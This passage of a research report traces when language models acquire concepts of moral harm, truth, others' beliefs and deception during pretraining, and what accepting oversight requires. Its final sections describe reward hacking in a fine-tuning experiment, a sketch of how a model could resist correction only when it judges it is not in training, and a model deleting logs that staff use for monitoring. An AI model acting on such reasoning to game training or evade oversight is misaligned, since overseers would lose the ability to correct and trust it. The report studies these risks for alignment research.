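| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.05% | 0.10% | Probe separates morally loaded words from neutral ones |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.16% | 0.29% | Held-out transfer has passed 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.26% | 0.48% | Average accuracy on context pairs passes 0.70 |
| 9,000 | 18.9 billion | 0.47% | 0.86% | Held-out transfer levels off near 0.82 |
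| 36,000 | 75.6 billion | 1.9% | 3.4% | Held-out transfer is 0.83 |

The onset of a concept here is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. For the context pairs this was step 5,000, but the onset varied with how Reblitz-Richardson divided the pairs into training and test sets. Across four divisions, it came at step 4,000 twice and at step 7,000 twice. Held-out transfer rose sooner, from 0.55 at the start to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000. This is probably because the onset averages over every layer, while the model represents the distinction most clearly in the middle ones.

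It is tempting to conclude that the model learns moral words first and moral meaning later. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the order of the onsets cannot establish this. The same study included probes for sentiment ("excellent food" against "terrible food") and for grammar (sentences with words out of order). The onsets followed the lexical floors exactly:

| Property | Lexical floor | Onset |
|---|---|---|
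| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | Step 1,000 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | Step 2,000 |
| Moral meaning in context | 0.63 | Step 5,000 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | Step 6,000 |

A probe passes a fixed threshold sooner when the words alone predict the label well. Held-out transfer is better evidence of when the model comes to represent harm and wrongdoing, because the words alone predict the label poorly there. By step 2,000, the transfer score was above the word-only classifier's. This was one checkpoint after the loaded words became separable, so any stage in which the model represented moral words but not moral meaning was short.

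Once probe accuracy levels off, it can't show how the representation continues to change. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to push the probe's accuracy below 0.6. For the context pairs, the amount relative to the size of the activations rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The absolute amount peaked around step 5,000 and then fell by half, but this doesn't necessarily mean the representation became more brittle, because the same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. The results give no sign that the distinction fades once the model has learned it.

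These dates suggest that a developer could delay value text without losing much of a long training run. Holding back all value text until held-out transfer levelled off would use about 19 billion tokens, or 0.5% of a 4-trillion-token run. In a shorter run, such as the 500 billion tokens that Minder and colleagues used, the share would be nearly 4% if the model needed as much text to reach the same point.

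This timing also affects how to test whether early value training is wasted. Most value text in the first few per cent of a long run would come after the model had formed this distinction. To test a model that still lacks it, an experiment would have to confine the value text to the first few billion tokens.

### Telling kinds of wrongdoing apart

A single "good or bad" signal would be a weak basis for teaching a model several values. Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of these six concerns on the loaded-word pairs and compared the probes' weight lists, w, as directions in activation space.

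The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two unrelated ones. The average would be near 1 if the model had one general detector for moral content and near 0 if it had six unrelated ones. In the finished OLMo 2 1B, the average at a middle layer was 0.26, so the six directions are mostly distinct but overlap somewhat. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, and found an average of only 0.013.

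This arrangement also formed early. By about 10 billion tokens, the six directions were related much as they are in the finished model. The average similarity rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then gradually fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The result is weaker evidence for six moral concepts than it may seem. Sentences about loyalty use different words from sentences about fairness, and the loaded-word pairs do little to control for that. Each probe was also trained on only 32 pairs. The part that the six directions share could be emotional charge, since a sentence about betrayal is more upsetting than one about a greeting. Reblitz-Richardson names the control that would separate moral content from emotional content but did not run it.

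Larger models make similar distinctions in text that nobody wrote for an experiment. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested seven pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The researchers derived a direction for each of five concerns from short written scenarios and checked whether it picked out the matching posts. It did so in all 35 combinations of model and concern, but sometimes only weakly. The lowest AUROC was not far above 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Authority was generally the easiest concern to detect and loyalty the hardest. These models had finished pretraining, so the results don't show when the distinctions emerged, but they make it less likely that the findings in OLMo 2 1B are specific to that model or to tidy sentence pairs.

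### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The model also has to be able to use a concept, which a probe doesn't test. A network's activations could differ between "protect" and "humiliate" without that difference affecting anything later in the network, and value training could hardly build on that.

Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing the model's activations and observing the output. They usually average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples, subtract one average from the other to get a direction, and add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. Persona vectors, which strengthen or weaken a model's character traits, come from the same technique.

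Qian and colleagues took such directions from Amber's halfway checkpoint and added them to AmberChat, an assistant made from the finished model. Adding a moderate amount of the toxicity direction cut the share of toxic output by about half, with almost no loss of fluency, while adding much more produced repetition and gibberish. A direction from the middle of pretraining therefore still represented much the same thing after fine-tuning. This gives reason to hope that a value attached to a concept during pretraining will stay attached. But the experiment changed the assistant's behaviour, not the checkpoint's, so it doesn't show that the halfway checkpoint itself used the direction. The halfway point is also far later than the dates in the table.

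*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives stronger evidence that models use their moral representations. Adding the direction for a moral concern changed the models' answers on a moral questionnaire, and in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the change was nearly proportional to the amount added. Half of the 14 models had received no post-training, so pretraining alone can produce moral representations that affect what a model says, at least when it rates general statements about morality.

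No comparable experiment covers the first few billion tokens. The nearest is an exploratory test in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* on three checkpoints of a larger model, Olmo 3 7B. Intervening on the activations had almost no effect on how the model handled moral sentences at step 0 and a large effect by the middle of training. The effect was greatest in the first few layers, whereas probes did best in the middle of the network. This suggests that the layers where a probe reads a property most easily need not be those where the property most affects the output. However, the test did not include non-moral sentences, which the intervention might affect just as much. It also used no checkpoints between step 0 and step 705,000, and the smaller model's whole timeline would fit into a small part of that gap.

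Reblitz-Richardson also applied the six probes, which were trained on short, plain statements, to brief stories in which two concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The probes for authority and loyalty classified the stories barely better than chance. However, the probe directions ranked the story above a matching neutral sentence in over 90% of pairs. The moral signal was still present, but the cut-off that worked for plain statements was wrong for stories.

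New probes trained on the stories averaged 94%, with only a handful of test examples for each. Reblitz-Richardson found that the two conflicting concerns contributed about equally to the direction for a dilemma, and suggests that the model represents the conflict itself before any choice between them. However, the two concerns accounted for only about 12% of that direction, and some of the rest may reflect the style of a story. The probes also only distinguish a dilemma from a neutral sentence, so they don't test whether the model can tell a good resolution from a bad one.

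The car seller's half-truth is harder still, because the wrong is in what he leaves out, whereas the context pairs always state the difference in a word or two. Their labels also match honesty poorly, since "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" is labeled moral. A probe trained on such pairs learns to detect whether an act is good overall, regardless of whether it involves a lie. A developer who wanted to teach "do not deceive" at step 9,000 could reasonably expect the model to distinguish good acts from bad in some general way, but these experiments give much less reason to expect it to have a concept of deception.

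### Larger models

Nobody has yet tested the context pairs during the pretraining of a larger model, so it is unclear how much of the result is specific to a model of this size. Averaged over layers, accuracy levelled off at 0.77 for both the context pairs and grammar, well below the 0.96 for loaded words. A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to do better, or the method may be limiting accuracy, because averaging the activations over a whole sentence discards much of the information about word order. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the test at 7 and 32 billion parameters. If accuracy on moral context rose with size while accuracy on grammar did not, the limit would lie in the small model.

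The distinction could form earlier or later in other models. A larger model may learn more from each token and form it sooner. A model trained first on computer code might form it later, because its first 10 billion tokens could contain far fewer stories about lying and kindness. All the results on timing come from one family of models, trained mostly on English.

The existing checkpoints of larger models are too far apart to settle this. Reblitz-Richardson examined 20 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B that are about 500 billion tokens apart on average, while the whole rise in held-out transfer took under 20 billion tokens in the smaller model. Ai2 made the closely spaced checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B by rerunning the start of its training, which gave a close but not identical copy of the original. The same could work for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. Repeating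 the first 20 billion would take about 0.3% of the original compute.

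## When does a model come to represent truth and honesty?

Honesty is harder to learn than a general distinction between good and bad acts because a model may have to distinguish true statements from false ones, represent what a speaker believes, recognise an intent to mislead, and be disposed not to mislead anyone itself. The first three belong to the concept of honesty, and the fourth is the value.

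### One seller, four remarks

The man selling the flooded car could say several things to a buyer who knows nothing about the flood:

| What the seller says | Is it true? | Does he believe it? | Does he mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has been in a flood." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It has never been in a flood." (The last owner hid the damage from him.) | No | Yes | No |
| "It has never been in a flood." (He knows that it has.) | No | No | Yes |
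| "It has had one careful owner." (He leaves out the flood.) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that represented only truth would group the candid remark with the half-truth, and the honest mistake with the lie. If developers trained it to favour honest sellers, it would learn to favour sellers who say true things, including those who tell half-truths. To separate the mistake from the lie, it has to represent what the seller believes. Separating the half-truth from the candid remark is harder, because the model also has to represent the false conclusion the buyer will draw and the seller's desire for the buyer to draw it.

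A model could fill in the whole table correctly and still write the misleading advertisement. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that counts a model's false claims as deception only after checking that the model knows what a customer is entitled to. Among 18 finished models, some rarely made false claims when they had only an incentive to do so, while others made them in several domains. Training aimed at honesty lowered the rate of deception.

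### Why predicting text might teach a model what is true

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

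They tested this on artificial texts of four tokens: a subject x, its attribute y, another subject x′ and its attribute y′. An example would be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a model has memorised the facts but ignores whether the text is truthful. The best it can do at the end is to give the correct attribute a probability of

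ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

where A is the number of possible attributes. A model that compares y with what it knows about x can be almost certain of the correct attribute in a truthful text, and can spread its probability evenly in a false one. If A is very large, this lowers the average loss on y′ by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half the texts are false, but only 0.056 when 1% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a small network to learn the distinction. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples, but a probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500. When none of the texts were false, the separation never appeared, presumably because checking a statement brings no benefit if every statement is true.

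In a simplified version of the network, the researchers worked out how it makes the comparison. The network adds what it has stored about x to its representation of y. If the two match, they partly cancel, leaving smaller activations overall. Layer normalisation then rescales all activations to the same size, which strengthens whatever remains, including the prediction of y′. The network's prediction is therefore more confident after a true statement, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

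Evidence from large models supports the account of why models represent truth better than the account of how they compute it. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones, and adding a truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability. But in Pythia-6.9B, another open model, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal, which builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possibility among others.

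Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is also indirect. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article both carried the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means that the article presents an event as not having happened, which an accurate article may well do.

"Truth" in this account means agreement with most of the training text on a subject, so a widespread misconception would count as true. This definition may be good enough for questions about capital cities, but it isn't enough for a developer who wants a model to be honest about contested matters.

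### Truth across checkpoints

Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a series of factual statements in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and whether a probe could distinguish the true contexts from the false ones.

| Step | Share of pretraining | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
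|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 2.1% | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 56% | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The untrained network scores 0.383 when it should score close to 0.5, so these figures can evidently be off by 0.1 or more. The score of 0.587 at step 3,000 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth by then. The signal is clear by step 20,000, so this model starts to represent truth somewhere between about 2% and 14% of the way through pretraining. The two phases overlap more than in the small network, probably because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts.

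A newer study, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), found a usable signal earlier in training, in larger training runs. It reports how well probes trained on a million labelled statements could detect truth in OLMo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps (less than 1% of pretraining), 0.151 by the end of pretraining and 0.105 by the end of midtraining. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.177 after 15,000 steps and 0.072 in the released base model. Post-training lowered the error further in both models.

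The moral distinction in OLMo 2 1B levelled off after about 0.5% of pretraining, but a model's ability to detect falsehood keeps growing as it learns facts, because it cannot recognise a false statement about a subject it knows nothing about. There is therefore no single checkpoint after which the model "has" truth. A lesson about not saying false things could apply early to the facts the model already knows, and it would have to extend to the rest later.

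Probes for truth can be misleading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that in a model's early layers, probes mostly depend on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A direction found there classifies affirmative statements correctly but gets their negated versions backwards. A direction that works for both becomes dominant only in the middle layers. An estimate of when a model begins to represent truth is therefore convincing only if the probe also correctly classifies negated sentences like "Paris is not in France".

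The truth signal is at least a product of training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B when the model had random parameters, and 1.0 when it had its pretrained parameters.

A truth direction from Amber's halfway checkpoint changed the finished assistant's behaviour, as the toxicity direction did. When Qian and colleagues added it, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, rose from 39% to 73%. A direction taken from the assistant itself raised the share to 70%. The assistant's answers remained almost as informative as before, so the gain did not come from avoiding the questions.

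Most of these tests use general knowledge, such as capitals and nationalities. The seller's lie concerns a fact about one car, which the model can only learn from the conversation. Remembering what has happened in a story, and who knows about it, is a different skill.

### Tracking what somebody else believes

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one version, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The child has to say where David will look. The right answer is the garage, although the wine is no longer there. In a control version, David watches Marta move the wine, and the right answer is the fridge.

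Two groups have run this test on checkpoints of OLMo 2, using the same 192 passages. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to each location after an ending such as "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that the model mastered English grammar very early but took far longer to beat chance on this test as a whole. Their figures conflict. They give 0.05% of the training data for grammar and 12.5% for beliefs, and call the second 25 times as long, but it is 250 times as long. Elsewhere they give up to 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for beliefs, a factor of at least 12. On any of these figures, tracking beliefs took at least ten times as much text as grammar.

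Even at the end of pretraining, the results were uneven. The table gives the share of correct answers for each size of model.

| Parameters | "Goes to get", David didn't see the move | "Goes to get", David saw it | "Thinks", David didn't see the move | "Thinks", David saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 29% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 94% | 19% |
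| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 98% | 35% |

A model that ignored what David saw would give the same answer either way, so its two scores for an ending would add up to about 100%. The smallest model does almost exactly this. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always names the wine's real location when the passage ends with "goes to get". The 13-billion-parameter model scores 94% on false beliefs when the passage contains "thinks", but it also tends to name the old location when David watched the wine being moved. Only the largest model does well in both cases, and only when the passage doesn't contain "thinks".

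Kouwenhoven and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People often write that somebody "thinks" something when it is wrong or uncertain, and that somebody "knows" it otherwise. A model can learn from this that "thinks" signals a contrast with the facts. To test this, they subtracted the activations for the "goes to get" passages from those for the "thinks" passages, and added the difference to a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. The model then did better on false beliefs in the "goes to get" passages and worse on true ones.

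*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found that success depends on both model size and the amount of training. Pythia models, which saw about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance regardless of size. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also failed to improve, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions improved only towards the end of pretraining.

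The 13-billion-parameter model was also asked simpler questions about each story. It learned to say where the wine was at the start and at the end before it did well on questions about beliefs, as one would expect if it were building up an understanding of the scene. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the old location, even though Marta had moved the wine herself and so must know where it is. It was also bad at saying who had first put the wine in the old location.

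This is the best support so far for premise 2, that models acquire the necessary concepts only as they become more capable. A developer might train a 13-billion-parameter model not to leave people with false beliefs, and find that it had instead learned to be careful around the word "thinks". A 1-billion-parameter model would have almost none of the necessary concepts even at the end of pretraining.

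Belief tracking also bears on premise 3, because a model that wants to mislead its graders has to represent what they believe about it. The skill that lets a model understand deception would therefore also help it deceive, so c and g may be closer together for honesty than for harm. But they need not coincide, because gaming also requires situational awareness and a goal to protect.

Both groups measured the models' predictions rather than probing their activations, so a representation of belief could form earlier than these results suggest. The passages they share come from only 12 basic stories, which makes the agreement between their results less impressive.

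### Intent to mislead

Nobody appears to have traced how the ability to recognize an intent to mislead develops during pretraining. Intending to mislead someone means wanting them to believe something false, so this ability may depend on belief tracking, in which case it should form no earlier. A cruder version might form sooner, since a model could learn that words like "conned" and "tricked" go together without representing anyone's beliefs.

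Research on finished models mostly looks for signs that the model itself is deceiving someone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on Google's post-trained model Gemma 2 9B IT and concluded that the probes detect an intent to deceive more than any particular subject matter. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) studies AI agents that run into an obstacle during a task and must either report it or carry on in a way that may lead to deception. It tests whether an agent's activations predict deception before the agent makes that choice, and whether changing the activations makes the agent more honest.

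A model may use different representations to recognise someone else's deceit, such as a seller's, than to recognise its own. To value honesty, the model mainly needs to recognise its own deceit, because that is what it has to avoid. Early in pretraining, it may have little deceit of its own to detect, since it is continuing other people's texts and has no settled aims.

### Character traits during pretraining

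Persona vectors come closer to dispositions than truth probes do, because they change how a model behaves. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, most of them from early in the run. They studied four traits:

- evil, meaning that the character sets out to harm or manipulate people;
- sycophancy, meaning that it agrees with the user whether or not the user is right;
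- impoliteness;
- humour.

A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction such as "be evil", so the researchers had it continue a text about a character called Alex. One prompt said that Alex acts "with intent to cause harm" and asked what he would do if he found his neighbour's wallet. A matching prompt described a harmless Alex. They used 20 situations and five descriptions for each trait. Another language model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. The persona vector, v, is the average activations for the harmful Alex minus those for the harmless one.

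To test a vector, they added it to the activations h at one layer while the model wrote answers to 20 new, neutral prompts:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push relative to the model's normal activations. This makes checkpoints comparable. The result is the rise in the trait score over answers written without the push.

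Working vectors first appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints the model's text was either incoherent or didn't express the trait, so the method could not produce a vector, and the representation may already have formed by then. The traits developed at different rates. The "evil" vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is common online and fairly simple to express, whereas humour requires a subtler command of language.

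Adding the vector to an early checkpoint changed what that checkpoint wrote, which is some evidence that it can use such representations, but the changes were usually modest. In one set of tests on a model without post-training, the average "evil" score was below 2 out of 100, and steering raised it by 4 to 26 points, depending on the kind of text.

The researchers also added vectors from base checkpoints, including those from the first 100 billion tokens, to the fully post-trained OLMo 3 7B. The vectors still strengthened the intended traits, though later ones generally had more effect, and the directions kept changing after they first appeared. Preference training did most to weaken the "evil" and sycophancy vectors, but it didn't remove their effect. This may be a sign that later training doesn't simply overwrite what a model learns about character in the first 1% of pretraining.

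The same experiment on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, gave more mixed results. The model's earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so the experiment can't confirm an onset at 0.22%. Persona vectors worked from that checkpoint onwards, and humour was easier to strengthen than in OLMo 3. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked on the finished assistant. But "evil" vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on it, so the evidence that early vectors for the trait most relevant to safety survive post-training comes mainly from OLMo 3.

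None of the four traits tests for an intent to deceive. Sycophancy is the closest to dishonesty, but a sycophantic answer isn't necessarily dishonest. If a buyer says that flood damage never matters and the model agrees, it may be flattering him, or it may lack the information to correct him. The definition of evil does mention deception, but Alex could score highly for evil by keeping the money from the wallet without lying to anyone.

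A closer test would use pairs of stories about the car in which the seller says the same false thing, once by mistake and once knowingly. Researchers could write the stories and record each checkpoint's activations on them, so the model wouldn't need to write coherent text first. If a direction found in the activations for some stories separated mistakes from lies in new ones, and adding it to the activations made the checkpoint continue an ambiguous story as a swindle, that checkpoint would have a usable representation of intent to deceive. The stories would have to leave out "thinks" and similar words, or the direction might reflect only the vocabulary.

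## What must a model understand to value oversight of AI?

People have long written about lying and cruelty, so both appear in many kinds of text that a model is trained on. Oversight of AI is a newer and narrower subject, and the model is one of the systems being overseen. Suppose a car dealer uses a language model to answer buyers' messages and notices that it leaves out flood damage. He tells it to stop answering in the middle of a sale, and its developers decide to retrain it. A model that values oversight would stop and let the retraining go ahead, even if it thought its answers had been fine.

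### What the concept consists of

This disposition draws on several pieces of knowledge, and ordinary text covers some of them much better than others.

| What the model has to understand | Nearest human case | Where the human case falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system is | A clerk who follows instructions | Nobody can copy a clerk or edit his judgement |
| That some descriptions of AI systems apply to it | A new employee reading the staff handbook | The employee already knows that he works there |
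| What it is to be corrected | An apprentice whose master makes him redo a joint | The apprentice can go on thinking that the master is wrong, but retraining may remove the opinion itself |
| What it is to be shut down | A worker whose supervisor sends him home | The worker still exists, and usually comes back |
| Why people want this power | An auditor who checks honest accountants as well as crooked ones | The auditor can read the accounts but can't alter the accountant |

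A model can learn much about authority and correction from stories about people, including why someone should defer even when they feel sure. A pilot who is short of oxygen often feels fine, so he has to descend when controllers tell him to, even if he trusts his own judgement. Training may similarly have given a model a fault that it can't detect by examining its own opinions.

The concept of shutdown is harder to learn from human life. The closest human equivalent to permanent shutdown is death, and in most stories a character who tries to escape death is sympathetic. A model that learned the concept from such stories could understand shutdown fairly well but still pick up the wrong attitude to it.

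To value oversight, a model must also know when a description applies to itself, and this requirement has the weakest human counterpart. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls this self-locating knowledge and gives the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He doesn't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know that developers retrain AI systems, and why, without connecting this to its own conduct.

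Pretraining does little to directly teach a model to make the connection, because it rewards predicting human documents, not accurate statements about the model. Berglund and colleagues thought that base models (those without post-training) at GPT-3's level did not know they were language models, but considered it plausible that larger ones would learn this during pretraining.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that post-training still supplies much of this knowledge. The researchers found a direction in the activations of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to the assistant's usual character. They added it to the base versions of the same models, which then tended to complete openings such as "My job is to" as helpful kinds of people. The direction apparently came to include being an AI only during post-training, though the base models may well have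 had a concept of AI elsewhere in their activations.

Developers may be able to postpone teaching the model that it is the AI being described. Early value text can describe a character called "the assistant", and post-training can later cast the model in that role. The model would not need to know during pretraining that it is the character, so premise 1, that a value requires its concept, need not apply to self-locating knowledge at the start. *Alignment Pretraining* used documents about AIs to try to produce this kind of effect. The plan does require the model to turn what it has read about a character into behaviour.

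### From description to conduct

Out-of-context reasoning is the ability to use facts learned in training that aren't in the prompt. A model that learned about oversight from documents would need this ability whenever somebody tried to correct it, because someone telling it to stop won't first restate the developers' principles on accepting correction.

Berglund and colleagues tested this ability with seven fictitious chatbots. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no examples of Pangolin's answers. They asked an ordinary question in English, named Pangolin in the prompt, and checked whether the reply came in German. With 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the described task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different paraphrases,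 it reached 17%.

A harder version left out the chatbot's name and mentioned only the company that made it, so the model had to combine two documents. The best score was 9%. This version is closer to oversight, where a model has to connect "I am an AI system" with "AI systems should accept correction".

Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, but even the smallest learned to recall them about as well as the largest. So a weak model can recite a principle that doesn't affect what it does. Small models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt spelled them out, which explains part of the gap in acting on the descriptions.

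Later work has used far more text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that assigns work by criteria such as skill and time since the last job. Another described clerks who minimise cost. Each model was midtrained on one set, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. Because these examples fit both motives equally well, any preference between them had to come largely from the documents.

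The documents had a large effect on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. When the two motives conflicted, the version trained on the charter chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the version trained on cost chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. The documents also affected models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, behaved the same whether it was trained on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of them.

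This looks like good support for premise 2, at least for values taught through description. But there is no general threshold between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Berglund and colleagues found some out-of-context reasoning in a model with 7 billion parameters, though on tasks much simpler than the charter, which makes a model compare several crews on several rules. The small Gemma may have failed at this comparison rather than at applying the documents to itself. Baines and colleagues also trained most of their models only once.

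Whether a model can learn from descriptions depends on its size, but early value training also depends on when in training that ability appears. The closest evidence is a study by Ye and colleagues, described in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026). In that study, networks trained from scratch on artificial symbols first memorised facts, then combined them in familiar settings, and only later combined them across settings. If language models follow the same order, an early checkpoint could store a document about oversight well before it could use it, though the stored text might still become useful later.

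Even a capable model may state a principle without following it. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew. The charter-trained GLM model then chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time, but still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. In a separate experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned about the charter in writing, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

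The models also complied poorly with rules they had read about but never practised. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew appeared in the documents but never determined the answer to a practice example. Reading the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. Poor compliance with unpractised rules matters for oversight because developers can't demonstrate every way they may need to correct a system.

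Other results with documents are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they had read about beforehand. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in a scoring system, as a service to developers because it exposes the flaws. The documents were meant to stop the model from misbehaving more widely after it learned to reward hack, but they did not. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length.

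According to *Social Priors* (2026), models can adopt claims that their training documents explicitly mark as false. A document saying that AIs don't resist being switched off might therefore strengthen a model's association between AIs and resistance. Weak models seem especially likely to make this mistake, though nobody appears to have tested this for claims about oversight.

### The overlap with evasion

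Explaining oversight to a model also teaches it something about how to evade oversight. It learns that people watch AI systems, what they look for, and what they do when they find it. If supporting oversight took exactly the same knowledge as evading it, a model at c (the point at which the concept is usable) would already know most of what it needs to game its training, and there would be almost no safe interval for teaching this value.

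One of the experiments by Berglund and colleagues shows how close the two can be. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the descriptions of the chatbots and then trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · German(y)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 if the review y is in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. A model that had not read about Pangolin never found the large bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The model that had read about it was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. The ability that would let a model act on a description of good conduct also let it exploit a flaw in its reward.

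However, the model showed no sign of knowing it was in training when it exploited the reward. The description made German replies more likely, and training then reinforced them. Gaming training also requires situational awareness.

To accept correction, a model needs only part of that awareness. It needs some general knowledge of how developers train and use models and, eventually, the self-locating knowledge. It doesn't need to tell training or testing from ordinary use, because a model that supports oversight stops when the dealer tells it to, whether the dealer is real or part of a test.

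To evade oversight selectively, a model must be able to tell training from ordinary use. Suppose a model resists correction whenever it judges that it is in ordinary use, and its judgement is right with probability q in both settings. It then resists with probability q in use and 1 − q in training. At q = 0.5 it resists equally often in both, so its developers see the resistance and can train against it. At q = 0.99 it resists once in a hundred times during training and almost always afterwards. The models with 2 billion parameters or fewer that Nayan and colleagues tested performed close to chance on a similar distinction. Such a model could be trained to stop on request, and would have no reliable way to resist only after training.

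So the overlap is incomplete, and a model could favour being corrected before it can tell when it is in training. At that stage, it could favour a simple version of the value, such as stopping when the person in charge says so. A more demanding version, which includes not undermining oversight by accident, restores much of the overlap. Suppose the dealer's model has access to his computer and deletes old log files to free up space. If his staff use those files to check what it has been telling buyers, it has damaged their oversight without disobeying anyone. To avoid this, the model has to know how people monitor it, and it would need the same knowledge to evade monitoring.

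*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that the remaining gap will close as models reason better. In its example, a model starts from the premise that systems trained on human preferences give answers that people like, notices that its own answers are like this, and infers that it was probably trained this way. The paper presents this as a strict deduction, but the premise doesn't rule out other causes of agreeable answers, so the conclusion is at most probable. The inference also wouldn't tell the model whether the present conversation is part of training, since it concerns only how developers trained the model in general. The argument is more worrying for late checkpoints than for early ones, since a model in early pretraining has no settled pattern of answers to reason from.

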